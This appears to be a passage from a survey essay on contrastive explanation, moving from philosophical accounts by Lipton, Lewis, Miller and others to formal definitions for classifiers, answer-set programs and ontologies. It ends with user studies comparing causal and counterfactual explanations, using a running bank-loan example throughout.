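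Lipton's argument applies to some logic-based AI systems more than others. His second premise is false for the bank's software. A solver can find, in three queries, a set of facts that guarantees Ana's refusal, so there is no need to settle for a kind of sufficiency that is easier to establish. The fourth premise is a more serious problem for diagnosis. If an engineer's background theory states that a pipe does not burst, the theory cannot explain why the pressure rose rather than the pipe bursting.

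The fifth premise applies to AXps. Ana's AXp guarantees her refusal, but it doesn't show which of its facts would have been false if the bank had approved her, so she might change the wrong one, like the owner of the smoking car.

An answer that is sufficient only given the facts two cases share has the same drawback as a bare counterfactual, because it leaves those facts out. If a friend with a good income and a steady job got the loan, "she has a steady job" is a complete answer for Carla only as long as Carla keeps her good income.

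### Whether contrasts reduce to ordinary explanations

On Temple's proposal, a contrastive explanation would combine two ordinary ones, so explaining "P rather than Q" could never be easier than explaining P. Gijsbers discusses an example of Lipton's that suggests it can be. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but perhaps not why he went to *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all.

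The philosopher John Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, because someone can prefer one thing to another and still hate both. Suppose a man keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

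Christopher Hitchcock's version of the reduction avoids this problem. To explain why P rather than Q, we explain P while taking for granted that either P or Q happened. Given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which. Shan doubts that this counts as a reduction, because the assumption "P or Q" brings the contrast back in. That seems right, but Hitchcock's version does show that a foil contributes an assumption we don't have to explain.

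Others object that some questions have no foil. Someone might ask why there is a green flame here without wondering why it isn't red, or why there is a flame at all. We can always add "rather than not" to the question, but this rules nothing out. Gijsbers concludes that a plain question, taken literally, asks for everything that made a difference, and that a contrastive explanation is part of this complete answer. Since nobody can give the complete answer, he regards the dispute over whether plain or contrastive explanation is basic as merely verbal.

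Shan replies that if Gijsbers is right, the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation may not be worth keeping. But the distinction is still useful to the bank. The complete answer to why the bank refused Ana is finite, consisting of the lending rule and her form, and a foil determines which part to tell her.

### Two kinds of contrast

In his 2011 thesis, Gijsbers argues that "rather than" has two uses that philosophers have confused. "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than throw it away?" compares two possible outcomes of one case. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" compares two cases, each with its own alternative, since Smith might have stayed healthy and Jones might have fallen ill. Gijsbers calls this second use a *contrast of parallels*. We answer such a question by applying the same generalisation to Smith and Jones, namely that people get paresis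 if and only if they have untreated syphilis.

This weakens part of Lipton's criticism of Lewis. Lewis wrote about alternatives that could have taken place *instead* of the actual event, and Jones's paresis would not have taken place instead of Smith's. The examples of Smith and Jones and of India and Egypt may therefore fall outside Lewis's account. The example with two invitations still counts against Lewis, because a visit to Oxford would have replaced the visit to Monash.

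Splitting a contrast of parallels into two explanations can create a difficulty. Very few people with syphilis get paresis, so on some theories Smith's syphilis doesn't explain his paresis. Yet it seems to explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, since Jones didn't have syphilis and so couldn't have got it. Gijsbers thinks that syphilis explains both Smith's paresis and the contrast with Jones. But he allows that, if it doesn't, we could accept an answer that explains one half of the contrast and leaves room for an explanation of the other.

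The distinction also matters when writing a program to answer such questions. "Why 'beetle' rather than 'spider'?" is about two possible labels for one picture, while "Why did you refuse me rather than my friend?" is about two applicants, so the program needs the friend's application to answer it.

### Too many absences

Many explanations cite something that didn't happen. For example, the milk went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would accept her failure to do so as an explanation. Lavelle and colleagues call this the *many absences problem*.

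Read literally, Lipton's difference condition excludes absences, because it requires a cause that is present in the history of P. This would rule out saying that Daisy's plant died because she didn't water it, or that India had a famine because it had no food reserves. Lavelle and colleagues therefore allow an explanation to cite something present in either P's history or the foil's and absent from the other.

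They then use the foil to limit which absences count. If we ask why Daisy's plant died rather than staying alive, the foil is that it survives in the usual way, with Daisy watering it. The Queen doesn't water the plant in the foil either, so only Daisy's failure to water it is a difference between the foil and what happened.

Lewis was more permissive. He remarked that an absence of nerve gas is keeping us alive now, and thought that such statements are true but seldom worth making. Lavelle and colleagues say that in most contexts this one is not true, because "why are we alive?" has no definite foil. If people nearby were dying of nerve gas, its absence here would explain why we were alive and they were not, unless we were immune.

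They also describe testing such an explanation by making the fact's history like the foil's and seeing whether the foil results. Suppose Daisy's housekeeper failed to water a plant that already had a fatal fungal disease. Water would not have saved the plant, so the lack of it does not explain why the plant died rather than survived.

This solution depends on knowing what the foil's history would have been. For Daisy's plant, we have to assume that watering it is normally her job. Lavelle and colleagues reject an account that adds an abnormality requirement to a counterfactual test, but their own account seems to rely on similar expectations to construct the foil. The problem is much smaller for the bank, because the lending rule considers only three absences.

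### Whether every why-question has a foil

Miller makes the stronger claim that in everyday explanation, people always ask why P happened rather than some Q, even when they don't mention Q. Listeners are good at working out Q, the foil, from language and tone. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that too.

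The evidence Miller cites supports a weaker claim. Examples like Elizabeth's door show that a foil can change which answer is right, but not that everyone who asks a question has one in mind. He also cites research suggesting that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. In a later paper, Miller says that the foil is then what they had expected to happen. This is plausible for surprising events, but people also ask out of curiosity. A child who asks why the sky is blue may not have expected another colour.

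Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber reject the universal claim for roughly this reason. They think that people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer traces an unbroken causal chain. Miller also cites studies in which Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that users of context-aware applications often asked "why not?" This shows that explicit contrasts are common, but it doesn't show that other questions contain hidden ones. Likewise, the experiments he describes on how people use contrasts to select causes concern answers to questions with a foil.

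Miller's philosophical support is also weaker than it looks. He lists Lipton among those who argue that all why-questions are contrastive, but Gijsbers reports that Lipton was agnostic about this. *Making a Difference* says only that "many" why-questions are contrastive, and Lewis explicitly distinguishes plain questions from contrastive ones. We could save the universal claim by reading every plain question as "why P rather than not-P?", but this would make the claim almost trivial. Miller notes, following Lipton, that answering this question requires giving all the causes of P, which is not very useful.

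It is therefore reasonable to believe that why-questions often have an unstated foil, but not that they always do. A program that answers them still needs a way to identify the foil when there is one. Miller suggests asking the user or inferring the foil, perhaps from what would normally have happened, and concedes that asking may be difficult or even infeasible. A program that guesses wrong will make Willy Sutton's mistake and give a true answer to a question the user didn't ask. Stating the foil in the answer at least makes the mistake easy to notice, as in "the bank refused you rather than your friend because she has a guarantor".

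## Formal definitions of contrastive explanation

### A CXp for a named foil

A program that is given the foil can use it to search for a CXp. An ordinary CXp leads to some decision other than the actual one. If the bank can only approve or refuse, specifying the foil makes no difference, because there is only one other decision. Suppose the bank adds a third decision, referral to a loan officer. It still approves applicants with a guarantor (G), or with both a good income (I) and a steady job (J). It now refers anyone else who has a good income or a steady job, and refuses the rest. Ana, who has none of the three, is the only one of the eight possible applicants it still refuses.

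To name a foil c, we replace the condition κ(x) ≠ κ(v) in the definition of a CXp with κ(x) = c. A set Y of features then qualifies if

**for some x in 𝔽: xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) = c**

and a CXp for c is a subset-minimal set that qualifies. The deletion procedure still works, except that the solver now searches for an input in class c.

| Ana's question | CXps | Minimal sets of her answers that rule out the foil |
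|---|---|---|
| Why refused rather than referred? | {I}; {J} | {I, J} |
| Why refused rather than approved? | {G}; {I, J} | {G, I}; {G, J} |
| Why refused rather than anything else? | {G}; {I}; {J} | {G, I, J} |

The last row gives Ana's ordinary CXps and her only AXp. Two of these CXps are {I} and {J}, and changing either feature alone would get her a referral but not a loan. The row omits {I, J}, one of her two routes to approval, because a CXp cannot contain a smaller one.

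An ordinary CXp can describe a change that leads to a worse outcome. Carla has only a good income, so the bank refers her. Her ordinary CXps are {G}, {I} and {J}, the same as Ana's, but {I} describes the loss of her good income, which would lead the bank to refuse her. With approval as the foil, her only CXps are {G} and {J}.

The hitting-set theorem still holds within each row. Merging "refused" and "approved" into a single class, "not referred", gives a two-class classifier, so the ordinary theorem applies. The same argument works for any foil.

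But the sets in the right-hand column are weaker than AXps when the foil is named. "No good income and no steady job" guarantees that the bank will not refer Ana. It does not guarantee a refusal, because with a guarantor she would get the loan, so it explains why Q did not happen but not why P did. To guarantee a refusal, Ana's answers must rule out both referral and approval, which takes all three of them.

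### Two correct answers that do not fit together

A program could deal with "why P rather than Q?" by answering "why P?" and "why not Q?" separately. Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, show what can go wrong. They describe a knowledge base that determines who gets a job interview, with three rules:

- anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal gets an interview;
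- anyone who leads a group or has funding is qualified;
- no postdoc leads a group.

Alice has published in the journal AIJ, leads a research group and has funding from the NSF. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, which the knowledge base does not list as a journal. The knowledge base entails that Alice gets an interview, but not that Bob does.

One justification for Alice's interview is that she has published in a journal and leads a group. One abductive hypothesis for Bob is that AAAI is a journal and that he has funding. Each answer is correct and contains nothing superfluous. But if Bob compares them, he learns that Alice leads a group and that he needed funding, not whether Alice also has funding or whether he should have been leading a group.

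The answers don't match because there are two ways to be qualified, and the program used one for Alice and the other for Bob. Choosing the shortest justification would help in this example, since Alice's funding takes one fact to state and her group takes two. But the definitions of a justification and a hypothesis don't require the two choices to agree. The loan rule can cause the same problem. "The bank approved Ben because he has a guarantor" and "you would have got the loan with a good income and a steady job" are both true, but Ana would struggle to see how they are related.

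Koopmann and colleagues prefer the answer that uses the same route for both people: Alice has funding and her publication is in a journal, while Bob has no funding and his publication is not in a journal. Mahmood and colleagues add that someone who receives two separate explanations has to make the comparison alone. There is also no way to define the best pair, because the two explanations may have nothing in common.

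### Causes of the fact and missing causes of the foil

Philosophers had proposed formal definitions of a joint answer before AI researchers did. Miller recounts one that Hesslow published in the 1980s. Suppose an object a has a property E, and the objects in some comparison class lack it. A cause C explains this difference if:

- any object in the comparison class would have had E if it had had C;
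- a would not have had E if it had not had C.

A dropped cigarette explains why one barn burned down and others did not, but oxygen does not, because the other barns had oxygen too. The second condition fails for overdetermined outcomes such as Ben's approval. Neither his guarantor nor the combination of his income and job would explain why the bank approved him but not Ana.

Miller knows of only one earlier general computational model, Kean's from 1998, which uses a knowledge base in propositional logic. Mahmood and colleagues describe Kean's explanations as differences between the minimal models of the fact and the foil, where a minimal model makes nothing true unnecessarily. In Miller's summary, Kean allows two kinds of explanation. Suppose the fact P requires a and b, while the foil Q requires a and c. A *non-preclusive* explanation cites b, which P requires and Q does not. A *preclusive*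 explanation follows Lipton's difference condition and also cites c, the missing requirement of Q. Both explanations omit a because P and Q both require it.

Miller objects that propositional logic is less suitable for contrastive explanation than a logic of causes and counterfactuals. He also points out that Kean's explainer has to find the explanation by abduction, whereas the explainer in Miller's own model already knows how the causes work and has to inform someone who does not. Miller's model fits the bank, but it usually doesn't fit a mechanic with a dead car.

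Miller builds his definitions on structural models. He writes Lipton's condition as a pair of events: c, which occurred and caused P, and c′, which did not occur but would have caused Q. The explanation is the difference between c and c′. For example, an explanation of why a program labels a picture "crow" rather than "magpie" can cite the absence of white colouring. It need not mention the beak or the feathers, since magpies have those too.

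The model covers two kinds of question. In a *counterfactual question*, "why P rather than Q?", the foil Q never happened. A *bi-factual question*, "why P but Q?", compares the present situation with another in which Q did happen. The other situation may involve a different person, as when Ana compares herself with her friend, or the same person at a different time.

Suppose the bank approved Ana last year, when she had a guarantor and a good income, and refuses her now that she has neither. The program has both of her forms, so it doesn't have to construct a nearby case, but it still has to check the lending rule to find which change explains the different decisions. The loss of the guarantor explains them, because she would have been approved last year even without the good income, and regaining that income now would only get her a referral.

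In 2021 Miller knew of no work on bi-factual questions in explainable AI. Clinicians in a study of a diagnostic system had shown some demand for it by asking to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. Miller also complained that most programs that answered "why not?" questions produced a counterfactual case without explicitly using its differences from the actual one.

### Two differences and a shared context

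Geibinger and colleagues give a definition that works in any logic with "and" and "not". It starts from descriptions of two cases, S and S′, and two properties, φ and ψ. S has φ and lacks ψ, while S′ has ψ and lacks φ. The answer consists of three formulas, θ, θ′ and χ, such that

**S ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ φ ∧ ¬ψ  and  S′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬φ ∧ ψ**

where ⊨ means "entails", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The context χ is true in both cases. The formulas θ and θ′ state what is different, and each is enough for its outcome when we add χ. The three formulas together must be as short as possible, measured by how often they mention a variable. Among the shortest answers, the definition prefers the one with the longest context.

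Suppose there are three variables, p, q and r. Only p and q are true in S, and only p is true in S′. If we ask why two variables are true in S but only one in S′, one possible answer is θ = q, θ′ = ¬q and χ = p ∧ ¬r. In both cases p is true and r is false, so the counts differ because q is true in S and false in S′.

We can also compare the properties themselves, without choosing particular cases. Then θ becomes "at least two variables are true", θ′ becomes "at least two are false", and χ becomes "at least one is true and at least one is false".

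Now take Ana's refusal and the approval of her friend who has a good income and a steady job. If the answer may only list feature values, the definition gives:

- θ: no good income and no steady job;
- θ′: a good income and a steady job;
- χ: no guarantor.

This is a good answer. It holds fixed what the two women share, as Lipton recommends, and each side also guarantees its outcome.

If the answer may contain other formulas, the length rules select a much worse answer. Let θ be "no steady job", θ′ be "a good income", and χ be "no guarantor, and a steady job if there is a good income". This answer meets all the conditions. It mentions features five times, as the sensible answer does, but it ranks higher under the definition because three of those mentions are in the context, compared with one in the sensible answer. Few people would understand it. Length is evidently a poor measure of clarity,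 so a program for applicants should use only lists of feature values.

When Ana asks about another outcome for herself, no second applicant supplies S′. Geibinger and colleagues offer two versions for this situation. The *counterfactual difference problem* requires θ and χ together to describe the actual case completely, so the shortest answer changes the least. The *counterfactual contrastive explanation problem* requires θ and χ only to guarantee the actual outcome, so the answer is the shortest pair of reasons.

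Their example shows that these aims can conflict. A classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels a bird a seagull if the bird has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question is large and has a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing.

| Version | Why it is a pelican | What would have made it a seagull | Features changed |
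|---|---|---|---|
| fewest changes | all five of its features | no pouch and a small body, with everything else the same | 2 |
| shortest reasons | it has a pouch | no pouch, a small body and a grey wing | 3 |

The version with the shortest reasons requires a grey wing, even though the bird does not need one, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". This is a reasonable way to describe the two species, but it would be bad advice for an applicant.

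Geibinger and colleagues prove that the version that minimizes the number of changes returns a smallest set of features whose change brings about ψ. If ψ is a named foil, this set is a cardinality-minimal CXp for that foil. For Ana, with approval as the foil, the set is {G}. Her other route takes two changes, so this version does not return it.

A CXp lacks the context, which gives the conditions under which the change leads to the foil. When the foil is a referral, one answer has "no good income" as θ, "a good income" as θ′, and "no guarantor and no steady job" as χ. Here χ shows that a good income leads to a referral only for an applicant with neither a guarantor nor a steady job. If an applicant with a good income had either one, the bank would approve the loan.

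Deciding whether a contrastive explanation of at most a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when we compare two cases or two properties. It is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete in both one-case versions if the description and the explanation must be lists of values. These problems are therefore as hard as classical abduction.

Geibinger and colleagues tested their implementation on decision trees with three or four levels, trained on three standard datasets. One tree labelled an iris *versicolor* rather than *virginica*. The context was that its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 centimetres long, and the difference was that they were at most 1.65 centimetres wide. With wider petals, it would have been labelled *virginica*. The paper's commentary attributes the change to longer petals, but under the paper's own formulas, a flower with longer petals would still have been labelled *versicolor*.

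### Changing the facts or changing the rules

In answer-set programming, a user writes a problem as a set of rules, and a solver returns solutions, called *answer sets*. The user may then ask why an answer set contains one thing rather than another.

*Explainable Answer-set Programming* (Geibinger, 2023) uses Miller's beetle example and keeps the rules fixed. To explain why the program did not choose another class, we do an ordinary counterfactual search for the set of facts that differs least from the actual ones and produces a different result. In this example, the beetle would have five eyes instead of two.

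Sometimes the obstacle is a rule. In Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, the manager of a troupe of animal musicians uses these rules for donkeys:

- a donkey over the age of 10 is old;
- an old donkey is sold unless it is a musician;
- a donkey is a musician unless it is sold;
- no donkey over 21 may be a musician.

The only donkey is 25, so the only solution is to sell it. Suppose the user asks why the donkey is sold rather than made a musician, and that the facts about the donkey must stay fixed. The answer has three parts. First, the donkey is sold because it is old and the rules require old donkeys to be sold. Second, it could have been a musician under the rule for keeping unsold donkeys. Third, the age limit of 21 prevented this.

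The method behind this answer comes from a 2023 paper by Eiter, Geibinger and Johannes Oetsch. It searches for a modified program that has a solution containing the foil but not the fact. The modified program must keep as many of the original rules as possible, and it may add facts only from a list the user allows. The method then compares the rules that produced the fact with those that would produce the foil, and leaves out the rules common to both.

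If the age could change and the rules could not, the answer would be that the donkey is too old. The answer about the rule is more useful to the manager, who can relax an age limit but cannot make a donkey younger. Ginsberg's users made the same choice when they told a program which sentences it could give up. The contrast does not determine what may change, because "sold rather than a musician" is the same question in both cases.

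Eiter and colleagues list fifteen methods for explaining answer-set programs. This is the only one specifically for contrastive questions, and they name no software that implements it. A user can instead require the program to produce the foil, then use another tool to find out why no solution exists. This addresses "why not Q?" but leaves the comparison to the user.

### Comparing two individuals in an ontology

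For ontologies, Koopmann and colleagues make the two halves match by using one pattern for both people. The pattern contains variables instead of names. In the interview example it has two parts:

- *commonality:* x has published at y;
- *difference:* y is a journal, and x has funding from z.

In Alice's case, the variables x, y and z stand for Alice, AIJ and the NSF. In Bob's case, they stand for Bob, AAAI and an unnamed funder that the program creates. Alice's version of the pattern and the common part of Bob's must both follow from the knowledge base. Each full version, together with the rules, must entail an interview. The pattern must not contain anything superfluous.

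Classical abduction rejects a hypothesis that contradicts what we know, which can leave nothing useful to tell Bob. Suppose funding no longer counts and only group leaders are qualified. The rules then give Bob an interview only if he leads a group, but postdocs cannot lead groups. Koopmann and colleagues allow the contradiction and add a *conflict set* to the explanation, which lists the recorded facts that would have to be removed. Here it contains only the fact that Bob is a postdoc. Bob can then learn that he would have needed to lead a group and that his present position prevents it.

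Many explanations can meet these conditions, including the useless one that Alice gets an interview and Bob doesn't. A program can prefer a smaller difference, fewer conflicts or a larger commonality. It can also use facts that the knowledge base implies but doesn't record. Suppose professors are qualified, and anyone who is both qualified and a nominee gets a job offer. The records show that Alice is a professor and a nominee, and that Bob is qualified. If the program may use only recorded facts, it will cite both Alice's professorship and her nomination. If it may also use implied facts, it can infer that Alice is qualified too and cite only the nomination, which tells Bob that he didn't need to be a professor.

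The preferences differ greatly in computational complexity. If differences are compared by set inclusion, a program can find a minimal one with a polynomial number of entailment checks. It starts with a structure that pairs every individual on Alice's side with every individual on Bob's, then removes whatever it can. Minimising conflicts is much harder because avoiding a contradiction may require exponentially many individuals like Bob's unnamed funder. Checking that an explanation has a minimal conflict set takes exponential time in the worst case, even in a lightweight description logic.

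Mahmood and colleagues start from a justification for the fact and one for the foil, where the foil's justification includes an abductive hypothesis. In their hiring example, Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in pure mathematics. Adding only Bob's hypothesis to Alice's justification would not be enough. If the hypothesis is "mathematics is an AI topic", for instance, the result omits the fact that Bob publishes in mathematics, so readers can't see how the hypothesis would help him.

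They therefore compare the two full justifications and remove what both contain, treating "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" as the same fact with a different name. They also separate what is known about Bob from what the program has assumed. The remaining difference is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob would have to. The explanation changes with the foil. If Carl publishes in machine learning but has no recorded qualification, the answer to "why Alice rather than Carl?" is that Alice is qualified.

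This approach also handles contrastive questions about a single person, such as why Bob is a theorist rather than an AI expert, which Koopmann and colleagues do not cover. But deciding whether such a question has an explanation of at most a given size is NP-complete even in a simple description logic.

When comparing two people, Mahmood and colleagues prefer explanations with low *divergence*, meaning that the facts needed for the foil mirror those that justify the fact. In the simple logic, copying any justification for Alice and replacing her name with Bob's gives an explanation with zero divergence. This is fast and can simplify a complicated question. For example, in one family of knowledge bases they describe, a fact has 2ⁿ justifications that differ only in their rules. The rules cancel out in the comparison, so the only smallest explanation is that one individual has a certain property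 and the other lacks it.

Copying has drawbacks, though. In the interview example, it would produce the explanation that Bob has not published in AIJ and omit his AAAI paper, which the pattern used by Koopmann and colleagues matches with Alice's. Since every justification can give zero divergence, this preference also doesn't determine whether the comparison should use Alice's funding or her group.

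Both teams tested their methods on knowledge bases from a 2015 competition for reasoning software. They used different questions and machines, so their running times are only roughly comparable.

| Average per explanation | Koopmann and colleagues, lightweight logic | Koopmann and colleagues, richer logic | Mahmood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge bases tested | 14 | 67 | 41 |
| Facts that already hold for the foil | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
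| Facts missing for the foil | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Conflicts | none | 0.36 facts | in 4% of runs |
| Seconds | 2.84 | 8.81 | 0.39 |

Koopmann and colleagues' program answered about 70% of questions within a ten-minute limit, and its slowest answer took more than eight minutes. The slowest run by Mahmood and colleagues took under four seconds.

The averages in the second row are all below one half, so most explanations contained no shared facts. Koopmann and colleagues attribute the simplicity of their results to sparse records, in which an individual may be linked to only one other. The tests show that the programs can handle simple questions, but they are weak evidence for the advantage of a joint answer, because when one fact is missing and nothing is shared, a plain abductive hypothesis would have given the user almost as much information.

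### Where the foil's half comes from

A program with complete records for two people, as the bank has for Ana and her friend, can explain both outcomes together from known facts, without a hypothesis or an imagined case. The only extra work is to choose a justification for each outcome so that the two match. Explaining why Ana herself did not get another outcome does require an imagined case, so someone has to decide what may change and which changes count as small. Naming the foil narrows this choice but does not settle it, since Ana has two routes to approval.

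Joint definitions also differ in whether the user has to remember the shared facts. Mahmood and colleagues remove these facts, so the answer is short but no longer guarantees either outcome by itself. Geibinger and colleagues keep them in the context, so anyone can check each half against the rule. The bank could reasonably show Ana the short answer and give an auditor the full one.

The flagpole problem also affects joint definitions that rely only on entailment. Suppose a ten-metre flagpole and a five-metre flagpole stand in the same sunlight, and the answer may mention shadows but not heights. Under Geibinger and colleagues' definition, "This pole's shadow is ten metres long and that one's is five" then counts as an explanation of why the first pole is taller. Miller's structural equations would exclude this explanation, because in them height determines shadow length.

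Abduction becomes relevant again when the knowledge base is incomplete. The knowledge base records no funding for Bob, but it does not entail that he has none. Answer-set programs treat what they cannot derive as false, whereas description logics leave it open. The knowledge base therefore does not support the statement "Alice has funding and Bob does not." It would be more accurate to say that only Alice has recorded funding. If Bob has a grant that nobody entered, he needs to correct his record rather than apply for another grant.

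## Which explanation helps whom: experiments and legal duties

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Experiments can show whether an explanation helps, but researchers measure this in several ways: whether people like the explanation, whether they can then predict what the system will do, whether they make better decisions of their own, and whether they follow the system even when it is wrong. These measures often disagree, so a study showing that people prefer counterfactuals, for example, doesn't show that they learn more from them.

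### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared the two kinds of explanation in four online experiments. Participants saw 16 cases from an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each case came with a one-sentence explanation, which was causal for one group (e.g. Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units of alcohol) and counterfactual for another (e.g. she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more). Other participants did the same with an invented app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle, a subject they had few beliefs about.

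In the first experiment, 177 people rated how helpful each explanation was and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated the counterfactuals more helpful, with a medium to large effect (partial eta squared of 0.11), but both groups predicted equally well. On average, participants got 66% of the alcohol cases and 56% of the chemical cases right, where guessing would give 50%. Celar and Byrne note that Warren and colleagues had found the same gap between how much people like an explanation and how much they learn from it.

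This experiment had no group without explanations, so equal scores could mean that both forms helped or that neither did. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) included such a group. Participants imagined having diabetes and received a computer's advice on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Some also read a rule, such as one that advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. Others read two past examples, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which different advice had. Both styles are contrastive, so the study does not test "because" against "if".

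After 18 practice cases, 45 people predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. Rules clearly helped people name the factor, but neither style of explanation significantly improved their predictions. People who had read rules also felt that they understood the system better than people given no explanation, but this feeling did not correlate with either test score. The task may have been too easy to reveal much difference, since people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, against 33% by chance. With 45 people in three groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest improvement.

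Other results are more encouraging. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that Wang and Yin found counterfactuals improved people's predictions of an AI's decisions but did not reliably raise their confidence. Van der Waa and colleagues cite work by Brian Lim and others that is some evidence against the view that a contrast always explains best. In that work, rules helped people understand a system, and rules about why it acted as it did helped more than rules about why it did not act differently.

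### Preferences change with the situation

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) tested which explanations people prefer in a building that runs on automatic rules. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six scenes in which a device did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

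Participants did not clearly prefer either form overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also ranked them last more often. On average, they rated the wording of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing. This pattern is plausible, but 17 people are too few to establish it.

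The explanations also differed in more than their form, as three of the scenes show:

| Scene | Causal explanation | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker is on | There is no meeting, and the social room is occupied | A meeting would have kept it off |
| A speaker stays off | No rule ran | It would be on if there were no meeting |
| The lights are at 70% | Only one person is in the room | They would be at 100% with a device connected to the projector |

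In the first scene, the causal explanation gives two conditions that work together, much as an AXp does, and the counterfactual reverses one of them, as a CXp would. In the second, the causal explanation contains almost no information, so anyone would prefer the counterfactual. In the third, the two explanations mention different things. In these last two scenes, people may prefer one explanation for its content, and their preference may have little to do with whether it is worded with "because" or "if".

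*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations of an agent's action with contrastive ones. BDI stands for "belief, desire, intention", a design in which programs choose actions to reach goals. If an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card, the full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wants kitchen coffee and that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The contrastive explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one keeps only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

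Winikoff analysed 104 responses about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The program had taken tossing the pancake in the air as the foil, so its contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had a different alternative in mind.

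Wording can matter as much as the kind of explanation. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), Swamy, Romano and colleagues had language models rewrite the output of standard explanation tools as feedback for students, following theories from philosophy and psychology. The 114 students preferred the rewritten versions 89.52% of the time. The rewriting changed the selection of facts, the style and the advice together, so the result doesn't support any one theory over the others. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), people rated a medical model's output as easier to interpret when it was simplified than when it was shown as raw logical rules. A solver's AXp is also a raw rule, so a bank that printed one unedited would probably make it harder to understand than it needs to be.

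### People's own decisions

In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that the data in the new cases were their own, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. People who had read counterfactuals were more accurate, meaning that they agreed with the app more often, but the effect was small (partial eta squared of 0.03).

The effect also depended on the app's decision. The counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate when the app would have judged the person under the limit or the chemical safe, while the causal group was about 8 points more accurate when it would have judged the person over the limit or the chemical unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions a bad outcome, which a counterfactual does when the real outcome was good.

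The counterfactual group was therefore more willing to drive in both safe and unsafe cases, since the accurate answer is to drive in a safe case and decline in an unsafe one. Its overall score rose because it gained more accuracy in safe cases than it lost in unsafe ones, but a designer of a drink-driving app is unlikely to consider this an improvement.

van der Waa and colleagues ran a second experiment on decisions, with another 45 people. This time the computer's advice was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants learned during practice where it tended to fail. Neither rules nor examples led to significantly more correct decisions than no explanation did.

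### Following advice that is wrong

Participants in that second experiment followed the computer's advice more often when it came with either style of explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong. This is a serious worry, but the evidence is indirect, because they counted how often people followed any advice, right or wrong. For rules, the difference was also barely significant (p = 0.049), and only when they left out one participant who had followed the advice just a third of the time. The evidence for examples is much stronger.

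Celar and Byrne tested wrong advice differently, in two further experiments with 184 and 186 people. They reversed every decision the app made and adjusted the explanations to match, so a participant might read that drinking less would have put someone over the limit. Counterfactuals now had no significant advantage on any measure.

The results depended on whether people knew the subject. For alcohol, participants found the explanations unhelpful and agreed with the app in only 42% to 43% of new cases, which is below chance, because they relied on what they already knew. For chemicals, they agreed with it about half the time and rated the explanations higher. An explanation can therefore help someone who knows the subject recognize a bad system, but a loan applicant usually doesn't know how lenders assess risk. This app was also always wrong, and people may find occasional errors harder to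 notice.

Explanations can also reduce trust in a system that works. In Winikoff's study, separate groups read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full group did, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than the group that read no explanation did. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less likely than those who had read none to think the system had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. Both systems were meant to be trustworthy, so the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a faulty one.

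### How few studies test formal explanations

None of these experiments showed people an AXp, and if any others did, they seem to be very rare. Even counterfactuals, which are far more popular, have had little testing. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations in AI, which found that fewer than 20% tested how users understood the explanations.

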